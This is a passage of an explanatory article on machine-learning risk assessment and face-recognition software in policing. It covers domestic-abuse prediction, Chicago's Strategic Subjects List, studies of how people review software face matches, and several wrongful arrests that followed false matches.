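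Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, tested whether models could assess risk better in Greater Manchester. They set aside about 16,200 calls for the test and checked whether police recorded violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year. Police recorded such an offence after 15.6 percent of the calls that officers had graded as high risk and 11.5 percent of the others. Officers had graded 1,702 of the roughly 1,900 cases with a subsequent offence below high risk.

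The researchers then trained one model on the DASH answers and another on two years of police records about each couple. In both, they weighted a missed case about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The best model using only the records missed 587 violent cases, about a third as many as the officers did.

Much of this improvement came from flagging more calls. The model based on records flagged about 45 percent of them, while officers had graded only 8.5 percent as high risk. A force could not give intensive protection to so many people, and violence followed fewer than one in five of the flagged calls. The researchers also set the model trained on DASH answers to flag about as many calls as the officers had. Violence then followed about 11 percent of the calls it left unflagged, compared with 11.5 percent of those the officers had not graded as high risk. That would mean roughly 70 fewer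 missed cases out of 1,702. Still, the model based on records was clearly better than guesswork. It caught 69 percent of the violent cases, while flagging 45 percent of calls at random would have caught about 45 percent.

The records may have worked better because a DASH interview often takes place just after an attack, when a victim may be too frightened to answer fully. Grogger and colleagues cite evidence that when victims said the abuser had never been in trouble with the police, they were wrong about half the time. Officers also had to weigh 27 answers in their heads and might never learn whether their past grades had been right. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza likewise found in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (2022) that DASH answers added almost nothing to their model's accuracy. Their models improved on officers' grades for all the ethnic and socioeconomic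 groups they examined, though not equally.

These comparisons may be unfair to officers. If a high grade leads to protection that works, no violence follows and the grade counts as a false alarm. Grogger and colleagues retrained their models without the high-risk cases and got similar results, which suggests that protection had not distorted the models much. But this test doesn't measure how many attacks the officers' high grades prevented. The models can't predict violence that nobody reports, or harm from controlling behaviour that leaves no injury.

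The College of Policing introduced a replacement for DASH in 2022, partly to better identify controlling behaviour. More than half of forces still use DASH, according to Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks*.

Grogger and colleagues suggest using a model when a call first comes in, followed by a more thorough assessment of the cases it flags. They also endorse the rule that people should override the model only because of information it doesn't have. An officer who lowers a rating because the abuser has few previous offences is probably making the forecast worse, since the model has already counted them, whereas one who raises it because the victim received a threatening text message that morning is adding new information. A force could distinguish these two kinds of override by recording the reason for each one, but not from the override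 rate alone.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first model behind this Strategic Subjects List estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two inputs. The first was how often the person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. The second was how often the person had been arrested with someone who had in turn been arrested with such a victim. Staff at headquarters reviewed the results and chose the final names.

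*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), RAND's evaluation, found that commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the list. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders simply told officers to make contact with the people on it, by visiting them at home or approaching them when they happened to see them.

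Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the next year, those on the list were about 50 percent more likely to have a recorded contact with police, but they were no less likely to be shot or killed. Police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. That estimate is based on only 14 arrested people, nine from the list and five from the matched group.

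The police department's explanation for the arrests was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers could not rule out that the list had caused more shootings, but they thought the department's explanation was more plausible. If it is right, officers were using a forecast of who might be killed to decide whom to suspect of shootings.

The list also predicted homicide victims poorly. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago the following year, three were on it. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but more than 99 percent of them survived the year.

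Later versions covered far more people. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score for their risk of being either the victim or the offender in a shooting, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before the calculation, even if the offence was minor or no conviction followed. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score. The scores stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2019, regardless of what people did during that time.

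Officers and commanders often misunderstood the scores. One district commander thought that about 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed only 16.3 percent as members. The only training material for commanders described an outdated version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training at all. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how officers used them.

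In March 2015, officers also began mentioning scores in their arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Commanders could use a high score as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The department ended the programme in November 2019, and the Inspector General advised it to delete the scores from its databases and make sure other agencies could no longer access them.

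## How well people catch the errors of face-matching software

Researchers can test human review better with face matches than with risk scores, because they know which answers are right and can count how often people reject a wrong result from the software. These counts are directly relevant to the detective in the theft case, who has to compare the doorbell picture with twenty booking photographs.

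### From a photograph to a similarity score

Face-recognition software finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512 long. To compare two faces, it calculates a similarity score that measures how alike their lists are. The program that Carragher and Hancock (2022) used in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* treats each face's 512 numbers as the coordinates of an arrow, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Developers train such programs until photographs of the same person give arrows that point in nearly the same direction.

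Suppose the software used three numbers per picture instead of 512, and turned the doorbell picture into (2, 1, 2) and three booking photographs into (2, 2, 1), (1, −2, 2) and (−2, 2, 1). Each arrow has a length of 3, so the score is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, divided by 9. The first man scores (4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89. The second scores (2 − 2 + 4)/9, or 0.44, and the third scores 0.

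The match threshold is the score above which the software reports a possible match. Carragher and Hancock's program had a threshold of 0.40, so it would report the first two men. At 0.60 it would report only the first. A score of 0.89 does not mean an 89 percent chance that the photographs show the same man, because that chance also depends on whether the thief's photograph is in the database and how many other men in it look like him.

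At a passport gate, the software decides whether a traveller matches one passport photograph. A detective's search compares one picture with every face in a database, so a chance resemblance is far more likely. If one in a million pairs of strangers scored above the threshold for a match, a gate would almost never confuse two people, but a search of 10 million photographs would return about ten strangers.

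### Why a list always has a top candidate

A search can also return a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes SARI, the system that Italian police use. SARI searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50, ranked from most to least similar and each with a similarity percentage, but it never declares a match.

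A ranked list always has someone at the top. If the man who scored 0.89 had never been arrested, the man who scored 0.44 would be first, and his rank would not show that the thief was missing from the list.

The software has become very accurate. *Face masks and fake masks* cites a test in which an algorithm from 2015 was 68 percent accurate and one from 2017 was 96 percent accurate. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray summarise current results in a 2026 article from the University of Reading. The 16 leading algorithms in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology miss fewer than 1 percent of the people they should recognise when false positives are held at 0.3 percent. False positives are slightly more common for non-white faces, but still below 0.5 percent. In data from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the system British police use for database searches returns the correct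 identity in 99 percent of cases. People, by contrast, have made errors on up to about a third of the pairs in two standard face-matching tests.

An accuracy figure of 99 percent can apply only to people who are in the database. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches and the offender is in the database in 400 of them. If the software ranks the offender first in 99 percent of those 400, the top candidate is the right person in 396 searches. The software also returns a top candidate in the other 600 searches, but it is always the wrong person. The top candidate is therefore right in only about 40 percent of all searches.

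A strict threshold would remove nearly all of these strangers. If the software wrongly reported someone in 0.3 percent of searches, about two of the 600 searches would return a candidate. A force that lowers the threshold to get leads from blurry pictures, or asks for a fixed number of faces, loses most of this protection and depends on whoever reviews the list.

### Sensitivity and response bias

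A reviewer can accept a wrong match because of poor sensitivity, which is difficulty telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, or because of response bias, which is a tendency to lean towards "same" or "different" regardless of how the faces look. Psychologists model the reviewer as having an internal cut-off, much like the software's threshold, and answering "same" when the two faces seem alike enough to reach it.

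Researchers calculate both quantities from two shares. H is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same". Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The measure of sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who guesses. The measure of bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards "same" and positive for someone who leans towards "different".

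In the following invented example, one reviewer judges the same kinds of pairs with no label, with the label "same", and with the label "different".

| Label on the screen | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Same" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "Different" | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |

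The reviewer tells faces apart equally well in all three rows. The label changes only how alike two faces must look before the reviewer calls them a match. The reviewer rejects 69 of every 100 wrong matches when there is no label, but only 50 when the label is "same". Hiding that label would lead the reviewer to reject 19 more of every 100 wrong matches, without any training.

### Picking a stranger from eight faces

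People have trouble with candidate lists even when no label or ranking influences them. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this with real Australian passport photographs. Each trial showed an applicant's photograph and the eight most similar faces that the software had found among more than a million. In half of the trials, an older photograph of the applicant replaced one of the eight. The faces appeared in random order, and participants had 18 seconds to pick one or say that the applicant was not there.

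| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Random guessing among the nine possible answers would have been right 11 percent of the time, so the passport staff could tell faces apart to some extent. But answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the staff did, while catching no fraud. Participants made errors about as often when the applicant was missing from the list as when the applicant was present, so they picked a stranger from roughly half of the lists without the applicant.

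The task is hard partly because the software picks out, from a million faces, the eight that are hardest to tell from the applicant. Aging makes it harder, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Detectives may also have old booking photographs, and a doorbell picture is usually worse than a passport photograph.

The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day, but those with more years in the job were no more accurate. Individual scores among staff and examiners ranged from 20 to 85 percent. White, Kemp and colleagues had already found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) that officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else, and that officers did no better than students.

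### What labels and scores change

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether labels affect sensitivity or bias. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers in Maryland who rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

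Volunteers wrongly judged 25 percent of the different-person pairs to show the same person when the label was "same person", 17 percent when it was "different people", and 19 percent when there was no label. They were clearly more inclined to answer "same" with the label "same person", where bias was 0.05, than with "different people", where it was 0.27. Sensitivity, or how well they could tell the two kinds of pair apart, was 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

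The labels moved ratings by 0.39 points on average. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step on the rating scale, but it was that large only near the middle of the scale. Labels from a computer and labels from a person had the same effect, although 18 percent of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8 percent said this of computers. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on greater trust in computers. It might be larger with software that is nearly always right.

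Telling people to disregard the software is a weak remedy. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) told some participants to do this, but the software's labels still influenced their answers. Naser and colleagues note that police officers are sometimes told to disregard similarity percentages.

Confidence scores can change how alike two faces seem without changing whom people pick. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of an armed robber with pictures of three other men. The researchers randomly gave the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated men with higher scores as looking more like the robber (4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 out of 7, respectively), but they picked each man about equally often. More worryingly, three-quarters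 of those who answered picked one of the three men, even though none of them was the robber.

The highest score always appeared first on the page, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of position. Most participants also failed an attention check. A second task replaced the scores with biographical details, again assigned at random, and participants most often picked the man described as having convictions for similar crimes. A criminal record next to a booking photograph may therefore mislead a detective more than a score does.

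### People with software and software alone

Carragher and Hancock compared people helped by software with the software alone. In their first experiment, 53 people judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with the software's answer on the screen. They knew the software was right 97.6 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.5 percent, while a group without software stayed at about 75 percent.

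Participants would have made two mistakes in those 84 pairs if they had copied the software's answers. They made about 14, because they overruled many correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Adding a similarity score to each answer made no significant difference. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, later found that people who were more willing to trust automation benefited more from it.

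The real program had judged every pair correctly, so Carragher and Hancock added the mistakes themselves. In their last experiment, one group used software that was wrong only about easy pairs, which at least 89 percent of people had judged correctly without help. The software was 90.5 percent accurate, and the researchers expected this group to do better by catching its obvious mistakes. The group scored 82.9 percent, and the software's wrong answers made participants less accurate even on the easy pairs.

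The results undermine the assumption that adding a person always makes the combined decision more accurate, but they do not show that police should act on matches without review. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a lost lead and a wrongly suspected person, while a reviewer's main job is to prevent wrong matches. Half of the pairs in the experiment were true matches, whereas most faces on a police list belong to people other than the one being sought. Software also occasionally matches people of different sexes, an error a reviewer should notice.

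Changing the display has helped only a little. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants worked with software that was about 93 percent accurate. They did about equally well whether they believed its accuracy was 95 percent, 70 percent or unknown. When pairs showing different people were rare, participants leaned towards answering "match", but their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

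In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people a similarity percentage next to the software's answer. Their accuracy rose by 1.13 percentage points, but only because they followed correct answers more often. The percentage did not help them reject wrong answers, and it made them more certain of their decisions. Most of the wrong answers had scores close to the threshold, so an explicit warning about borderline scores might help more than the percentage alone.

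The layout of a list can also matter. Naser and colleagues had 180 untrained people look for a face in lists of 50. When the face was absent, people who saw eight candidates at a time made fewer false identifications than those who saw four or one. But participants first had to memorise the face in five seconds, so the result depends partly on memory, whereas a detective can keep the picture on the screen.

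### Trained examiners and combined judgments

The seven examiners in White and colleagues' experiment are the best evidence that some people can do this work much better. They overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else but picked a wrong one far less often, though they still got about three lists in ten wrong. They had more training than the other staff, received feedback, and discussed cases with colleagues. They may also have been naturally good at the task and stayed in the job for that reason. The experiment included too few examiners to separate these causes.

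Examiners tend to compare faces feature by feature, according to *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*. The same article cites earlier tests in which examiners did as well as "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. It is unclear how far a police force could rely on super-recognisers. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to identify them or how much better than average they are.

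Software and examiners can do better together if neither influences the other. In a method called fusion, each rates the faces separately and a formula averages the two ratings. Suppose that, on a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person), the software rates an innocent lookalike at +2, and an examiner who notices a different ear shape rates him at −3. The average is −0.5, so the result is "different". *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one examiner with one algorithm gave perfect accuracy.

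Combining human and software judgments works best when the two make different mistakes. Carragher and Hancock found that same-person pairs with low software scores were often hard for people too (a correlation of 0.56). For different-person pairs, the link between high scores and human difficulty was weaker (−0.27). The weaker link is encouraging for police, because every wrong match is a different-person pair. A lookalike who fools the software is somewhat more likely than other strangers to fool an examiner, but far from certain to.

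### Reviewing a match blind

In a blind review, the reviewer compares the faces without seeing the software's score or ranking, or a colleague's conclusion. The reviewer can't lean towards a hidden answer, but the value of blind review depends largely on what happens once the reviewer sees the software's answer.

In the last experiment of their paper on the timing of advice, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge pairs of faces in two ways. In one, the software's answer appeared with the faces. In the other, participants answered first, saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer. The paper's percentages work out to the following numbers of decisions.

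| Outcome | Software's answer shown with the faces | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong, person's final answer also wrong | 73 of 258 | 97 of 258 |
| Software right, person's final answer wrong | 192 of 3,182 | 138 of 3,182 |
| All wrong final answers | 265 of 3,440 | 235 of 3,440 |

When people answered before seeing the software's answer, their overall accuracy was 93.2 percent, marginally better than the software's 92.5 percent. The difference in accuracy between the two ways of working was not statistically significant, but people who answered first caught fewer of the software's mistakes. In 66 of the 97 cases where they failed to catch one, they had already made the same mistake on their own, so their answer matched the software's. In the other 31, they had answered correctly but switched to the software's wrong answer.

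If the first answers had been final, people would have missed only 66 of the software's 258 mistakes, but they would also have contradicted it in about 340 cases where it was right. The software's mistakes involved only nine pairs of faces, so these numbers are a rough guide. Based on them, a force worried mainly about wrong matches should probably record the reviewer's first answer and not invite the reviewer to reconsider. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the force could drop the match or send it to a second reviewer who knows neither answer. Under either rule, the force would lose some good leads.

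Stewart and Kukucka describe a fingerprint experiment that also supports hiding the ranking. Researchers shuffled search results before giving them to examiners, who spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have since proposed removing the scores and shuffling every list.

The objection to shuffling is that it hides a useful ranking. If the software nearly always puts the right person first when he is in the database, shuffling twenty faces makes the detective look equally hard at nineteen strangers, any of whom could be picked by mistake. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which both novices and professionals made more errors with longer lists. A force could reduce this problem by shuffling only the top few candidates and leaving out everyone below a threshold.

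Hiding scores can't make a review completely blind, because the reviewer knows that the software chose every face on the list. A force could address this by mixing test cases into daily work. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches to measure errors, and a force could also insert lists that do not contain the right person. With both kinds of test, it could calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and bias. A reviewer with low sensitivity may need training or a different job, while one who tends to answer "same" may do better with less information on the screen.

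Test results are also a better basis than seniority for choosing reviewers, because years of service did not predict accuracy. White and colleagues cite evidence that working in groups and getting feedback on right and wrong answers improve face matching, but that some recommended training methods have no effect. Reviewers also need enough time, since *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that people rely more on the software when they have to hurry.

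Even a skilled reviewer who works blind can establish only that two faces look alike. The software listed the candidate because of that same likeness, so the reviewer's agreement is not independent evidence that the candidate was at the scene when the crime happened.

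## From a face match to a wrongful arrest

A face search in the theft case has returned a man's name, and the detective agrees that his booking photograph looks like the figure on the doorbell video. Several steps remain before an arrest, and at each one an officer could discover that the man is innocent. In the wrongful arrests that have come to light, officers mostly skipped these checks or relied on one that could not have exposed the mistake.

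### From the picture to the warrant

Police call this kind of search retrospective facial recognition, because the picture comes from an earlier event. New York's police have used it since 2011. Under the procedure in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a detective submits pictures of the unknown person with a case number, and a specially trained investigator picks the one to search with. A careful officer would first check that the face belongs to the offender. The doorbell camera may also have recorded a neighbour walking home at 1.50 a.m., and a perfect match to the neighbour would send the police to the wrong house.

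New York's investigators may crop or rotate the picture or correct its brightness, but not alter the face. Heavier editing can add features the camera never recorded. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University reported that New York detectives had searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because a man who stole beer looked like him. A careful officer would keep the original picture and compare every candidate with it.

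In New York, the search normally covers only arrest and parole photographs, and using any other collection requires approval from three senior officials. The officer should record how many candidates the search returned and where the chosen one ranked, because a candidate ranked ninth is a weaker lead than one ranked first by a wide margin.

Next, the investigator compares each candidate with the picture, looking at features such as ears, scars and tattoos. A colleague reviews the choice and a supervisor approves it. The laboratory results on face matching suggest that the colleague's review is more useful if the colleague doesn't know whom the investigator picked.

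The detective receives a report stating that the match is not probable cause. The useful checks at this point are those that don't depend on the man's face, such as whether he lives within reach of the crime, whether he is the right height, and whether he was at work or in jail at the time. In the theft case, the detective could find out whether the man has a silver hatchback and whether anyone has tried to pawn the plumber's tools.

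If the detective applies for an arrest warrant, the judge usually knows only what is in the application. A fair application would explain that the case began with a face search, describe the quality of the picture, and include any evidence that points away from the suspect.

The New York policy states that the department has never arrested anyone "solely based on facial recognition results". This statement doesn't specify the other evidence, which is often a witness's identification of the suspect in a photo line-up.

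### Why a line-up is weak corroboration

In a typical American photo line-up, an officer shows a witness a picture of the suspect among five pictures of other people, known as fillers. A pick normally counts as evidence because a witness who guesses will choose the suspect only one time in six. But this assumes that the suspect looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. A suspect found through a face search is in the line-up because he looks like the offender. The software may have selected him from millions of people, while the officer probably chose the fillers from a much smaller pool to fit a general description. A witness looking for the most familiar face will therefore tend to choose the suspect, even if he is innocent.

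Suppose 40 of every 100 suspects are guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. In the first row of this invented example, police found the suspects through tips about stolen goods, and in the second, through face searches.

| Source of the suspects | Guilty suspects whom witnesses pick | Innocent suspects whom witnesses pick | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
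| Tips | 24 of 40 | 3.6 of 60 | 87% |
| Face searches | 24 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 50% |

Witnesses recognise the guilty equally well in both rows. When a witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises from 40 to 87 percent if police found the suspect through a tip, but only to 50 percent if they used a face search, because witnesses also pick many of the innocent lookalikes.

The line-up can still be useful, because a witness who met the offender may remember his profile or the way his face moved, which a still picture doesn't record. A force could also make the test harder by using other high-scoring candidates from the same search as fillers, so that the suspect isn't the only lookalike. The fillers would have to be people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were in prison that day.

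The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) says that police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, in August 2024 for trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, in a city he had never visited. They had searched with a grainy picture of the suspect. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a tainted photo line-up followed, and then a warrant. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told Action News Jax that if police "juice a lineup procedure with a doppelganger", it is no surprise when a witness picks an innocent person. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) also accuses the police of concealing evidence that Dillon could not have committed the crime. These are his lawyers' allegations, and the suit is unresolved, but prosecutors dropped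 the charges.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has defended another arrest by pointing to a line-up. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports on Jalil Richardson, whom the office suspected of a car theft. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that the software had rated him an 85 percent match to a man in surveillance footage who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the sheriff's office called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox" and objected that blaming AI left out the victim's identification of Richardson in a line-up. The victim had apparently dealt with the seller in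 person, so the identification had some value. But it still partly relied on the same resemblance that the software had found, whereas the time cards were evidence that didn't depend on his appearance.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security contractor gave the police the store's video, and a Michigan State Police analyst searched a database using a dim still of a man in a baseball cap. An expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb, came up as the ninth most likely match. The analyst's report included a warning that it was not a positive identification and did not provide probable cause.

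A Detroit detective then put the licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to an employee of the security contractor. She picked Williams, and the police obtained a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the picture of the thief, he held it beside his face to show that they were different men. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

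The line-up failed because the contractor's employee had not been in the store during the theft. She had only watched the video, so she was comparing Williams's face with the same footage that the software had used. The police also had not asked Williams where he was that evening. He later worked out that he had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft.

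Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, apologised and blamed sloppy detective work rather than the software. The department had restricted face searches to violent crimes and home invasions in 2019, after the search for the watch thief but before the arrest. The rule would have barred that search, but it did not cover line-ups. In February 2023, after another face match and another pick from a line-up, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

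Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and accept new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed directly by a line-up. They may not hold a line-up after a match unless they first have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, and the department had to audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

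The line-up rule is the most important change because it makes the detective look for other evidence before holding a line-up. If it had applied in 2019, the detective would have needed evidence such as a record placing Williams near the store. No such record could have existed, so the inquiry should have ended there.

### The father in Jacksonville

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported the case of a 38-year-old Jacksonville man, called Nick in the article. Officers arrested him in a sting against people who seek sex with children online. He was charged with soliciting a child online and unlawfully using a two-way communication device, but he had done neither. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but they failed to remove a police report.

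The failure came between the match and the arrest. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, writes that the lead officer relied on AI to jump to a conclusion instead of fully investigating the crime. In an online case, police mainly need to establish who typed the messages, and the account, telephone number and internet connection behind them can all help. A photograph is a poor substitute because a person who solicits a child online can easily send a picture of somebody else, and a correct match would then lead police to the person pictured rather than the sender.

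The officer refused to discuss the case. Webster-Bass notes that the officer did not act dishonestly, and prosecutors kept her off their Brady List, which names officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. Their spokesman, David Chapman, said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". Treating an error differently from a lie is reasonable, but it means that a defence lawyer who consults the list in a later case will not learn that the officer once arrested the wrong man after relying too heavily on a face match.

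### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

In April and May 2025, someone with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, used their face-recognition software to search for the photographs on the suspects' fake cards. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who says she has never been to Fargo. The West Fargo police gave her name to the police in neighbouring Fargo.

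According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives then wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures from the banks. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged that a person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. The detectives' mistake had little to do with the quality of the software, because even a correct match between Lipps and the photograph on the card would not have identified the person at the bank counter.

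Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social media accounts. This was a chance to catch the error, but the detective would have believed that software had already matched the woman in the video, and such a belief inclines people to see a match. Finding out where Lipps had been would have been a better check. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reproduces a statement in which her lawyers say that officers knew she lived in Tennessee, and that there is no sign they investigated whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Her bank records later placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Wessler told A&E that the police also had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA.

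US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). The case ended 163 days later, on Christmas Eve. Reports differ on how long she was in custody, but MPR News' figure of more than five months fits these dates. She spent most of that time in Tennessee. The authorities did not move her to North Dakota until the end of October, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

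The Fargo police were not the only people responsible. FindLaw reports Zibolski's point that the county prosecutor's office applied for the warrant and a judge found probable cause. It also attributes the long wait to Lipps's challenge to her extradition. Zibolski said nobody told his department when she arrived at the local jail, and that his department could have resolved the matter sooner if it had known. These points have some merit, but the prosecutor and the judge depended on the detectives' account of the evidence, and an innocent person can hardly be blamed for resisting a transfer to a state she says she had never visited.

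The match led to an arrest in one investigation, but West Fargo's police, who had the same match, charged nobody because they did not think they had enough evidence.

Zibolski apologised for the effect on the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps, saying the investigation was still active. Lipps has since sued the city and a detective for $10 million. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the five rules in the chief's temporary order. Only criminal investigators may use face recognition, and a unit commander must approve each case and track each submission. Searches must go through state or federal bodies, and officers may not use another department's system.

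These rules would probably have prevented the misunderstanding between the two departments, but they cover who runs and approves a search, not what a detective must verify afterwards. Fargo Police Department's policy manual, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, does treat a match as only a lead, and it calls for officers to submit every available picture from an incident. Searching with the surveillance pictures as well as the card might have exposed the problem by pointing to different women.

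### Known cases and unknown searches

In January 2025 the Washington Post reviewed records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The newspaper also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time and found that basic police work, such as checking an alibi, could have cleared most of those people before they were arrested.

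In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites the review in support of a ban and reads the findings as proof that officers "routinely ignore protocol". The review shows that the problem extends well beyond one or two careless forces. It doesn't establish how routine the problem is, since a single arrest could put a department among the 15, and the 23 were not a random sample.

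The number of known wrongful arrests has grown since. Lancaster reports that by June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom police had arrested since 2019 because of false matches. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives a similar figure of over a dozen. News4JAX (2026), citing Dillon's attorneys, puts the number at more than two dozen. Those attorneys include the ACLU, so the gap may reflect a different definition or a reporting error. Nick's case became public only in September, so it is probably not in the June count.

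All these numbers are minimums, because the United States has no register of such arrests. A case becomes known when someone sues or a reporter finds it. The defendant has to learn that police ran a face search, which an arrest report may not mention, and then has to prove innocence. Several known cases involve people who lived very far from the crime. Randal Reid, for example, was driving in Georgia when police arrested him for crimes in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited (Fortune, 2023). Someone who lived nearby and was alone at the time would find it much harder to prove innocence. The known cases may therefore be the ones in which innocence was easiest to prove.

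Nobody can turn the count of 15 cases into an error rate either, because most departments do not publish how often they search. The founder of Clearview AI, one of several suppliers, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Dividing 15 by a million would give a reassuring but meaningless figure, because most searches never lead to an arrest, and the 15 cases involve several suppliers and are an unknown share of all the mistakes. The useful rate would be how often police arrest the wrong person after a match, but no one has collected the figures for it.

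### The Osorio ruling

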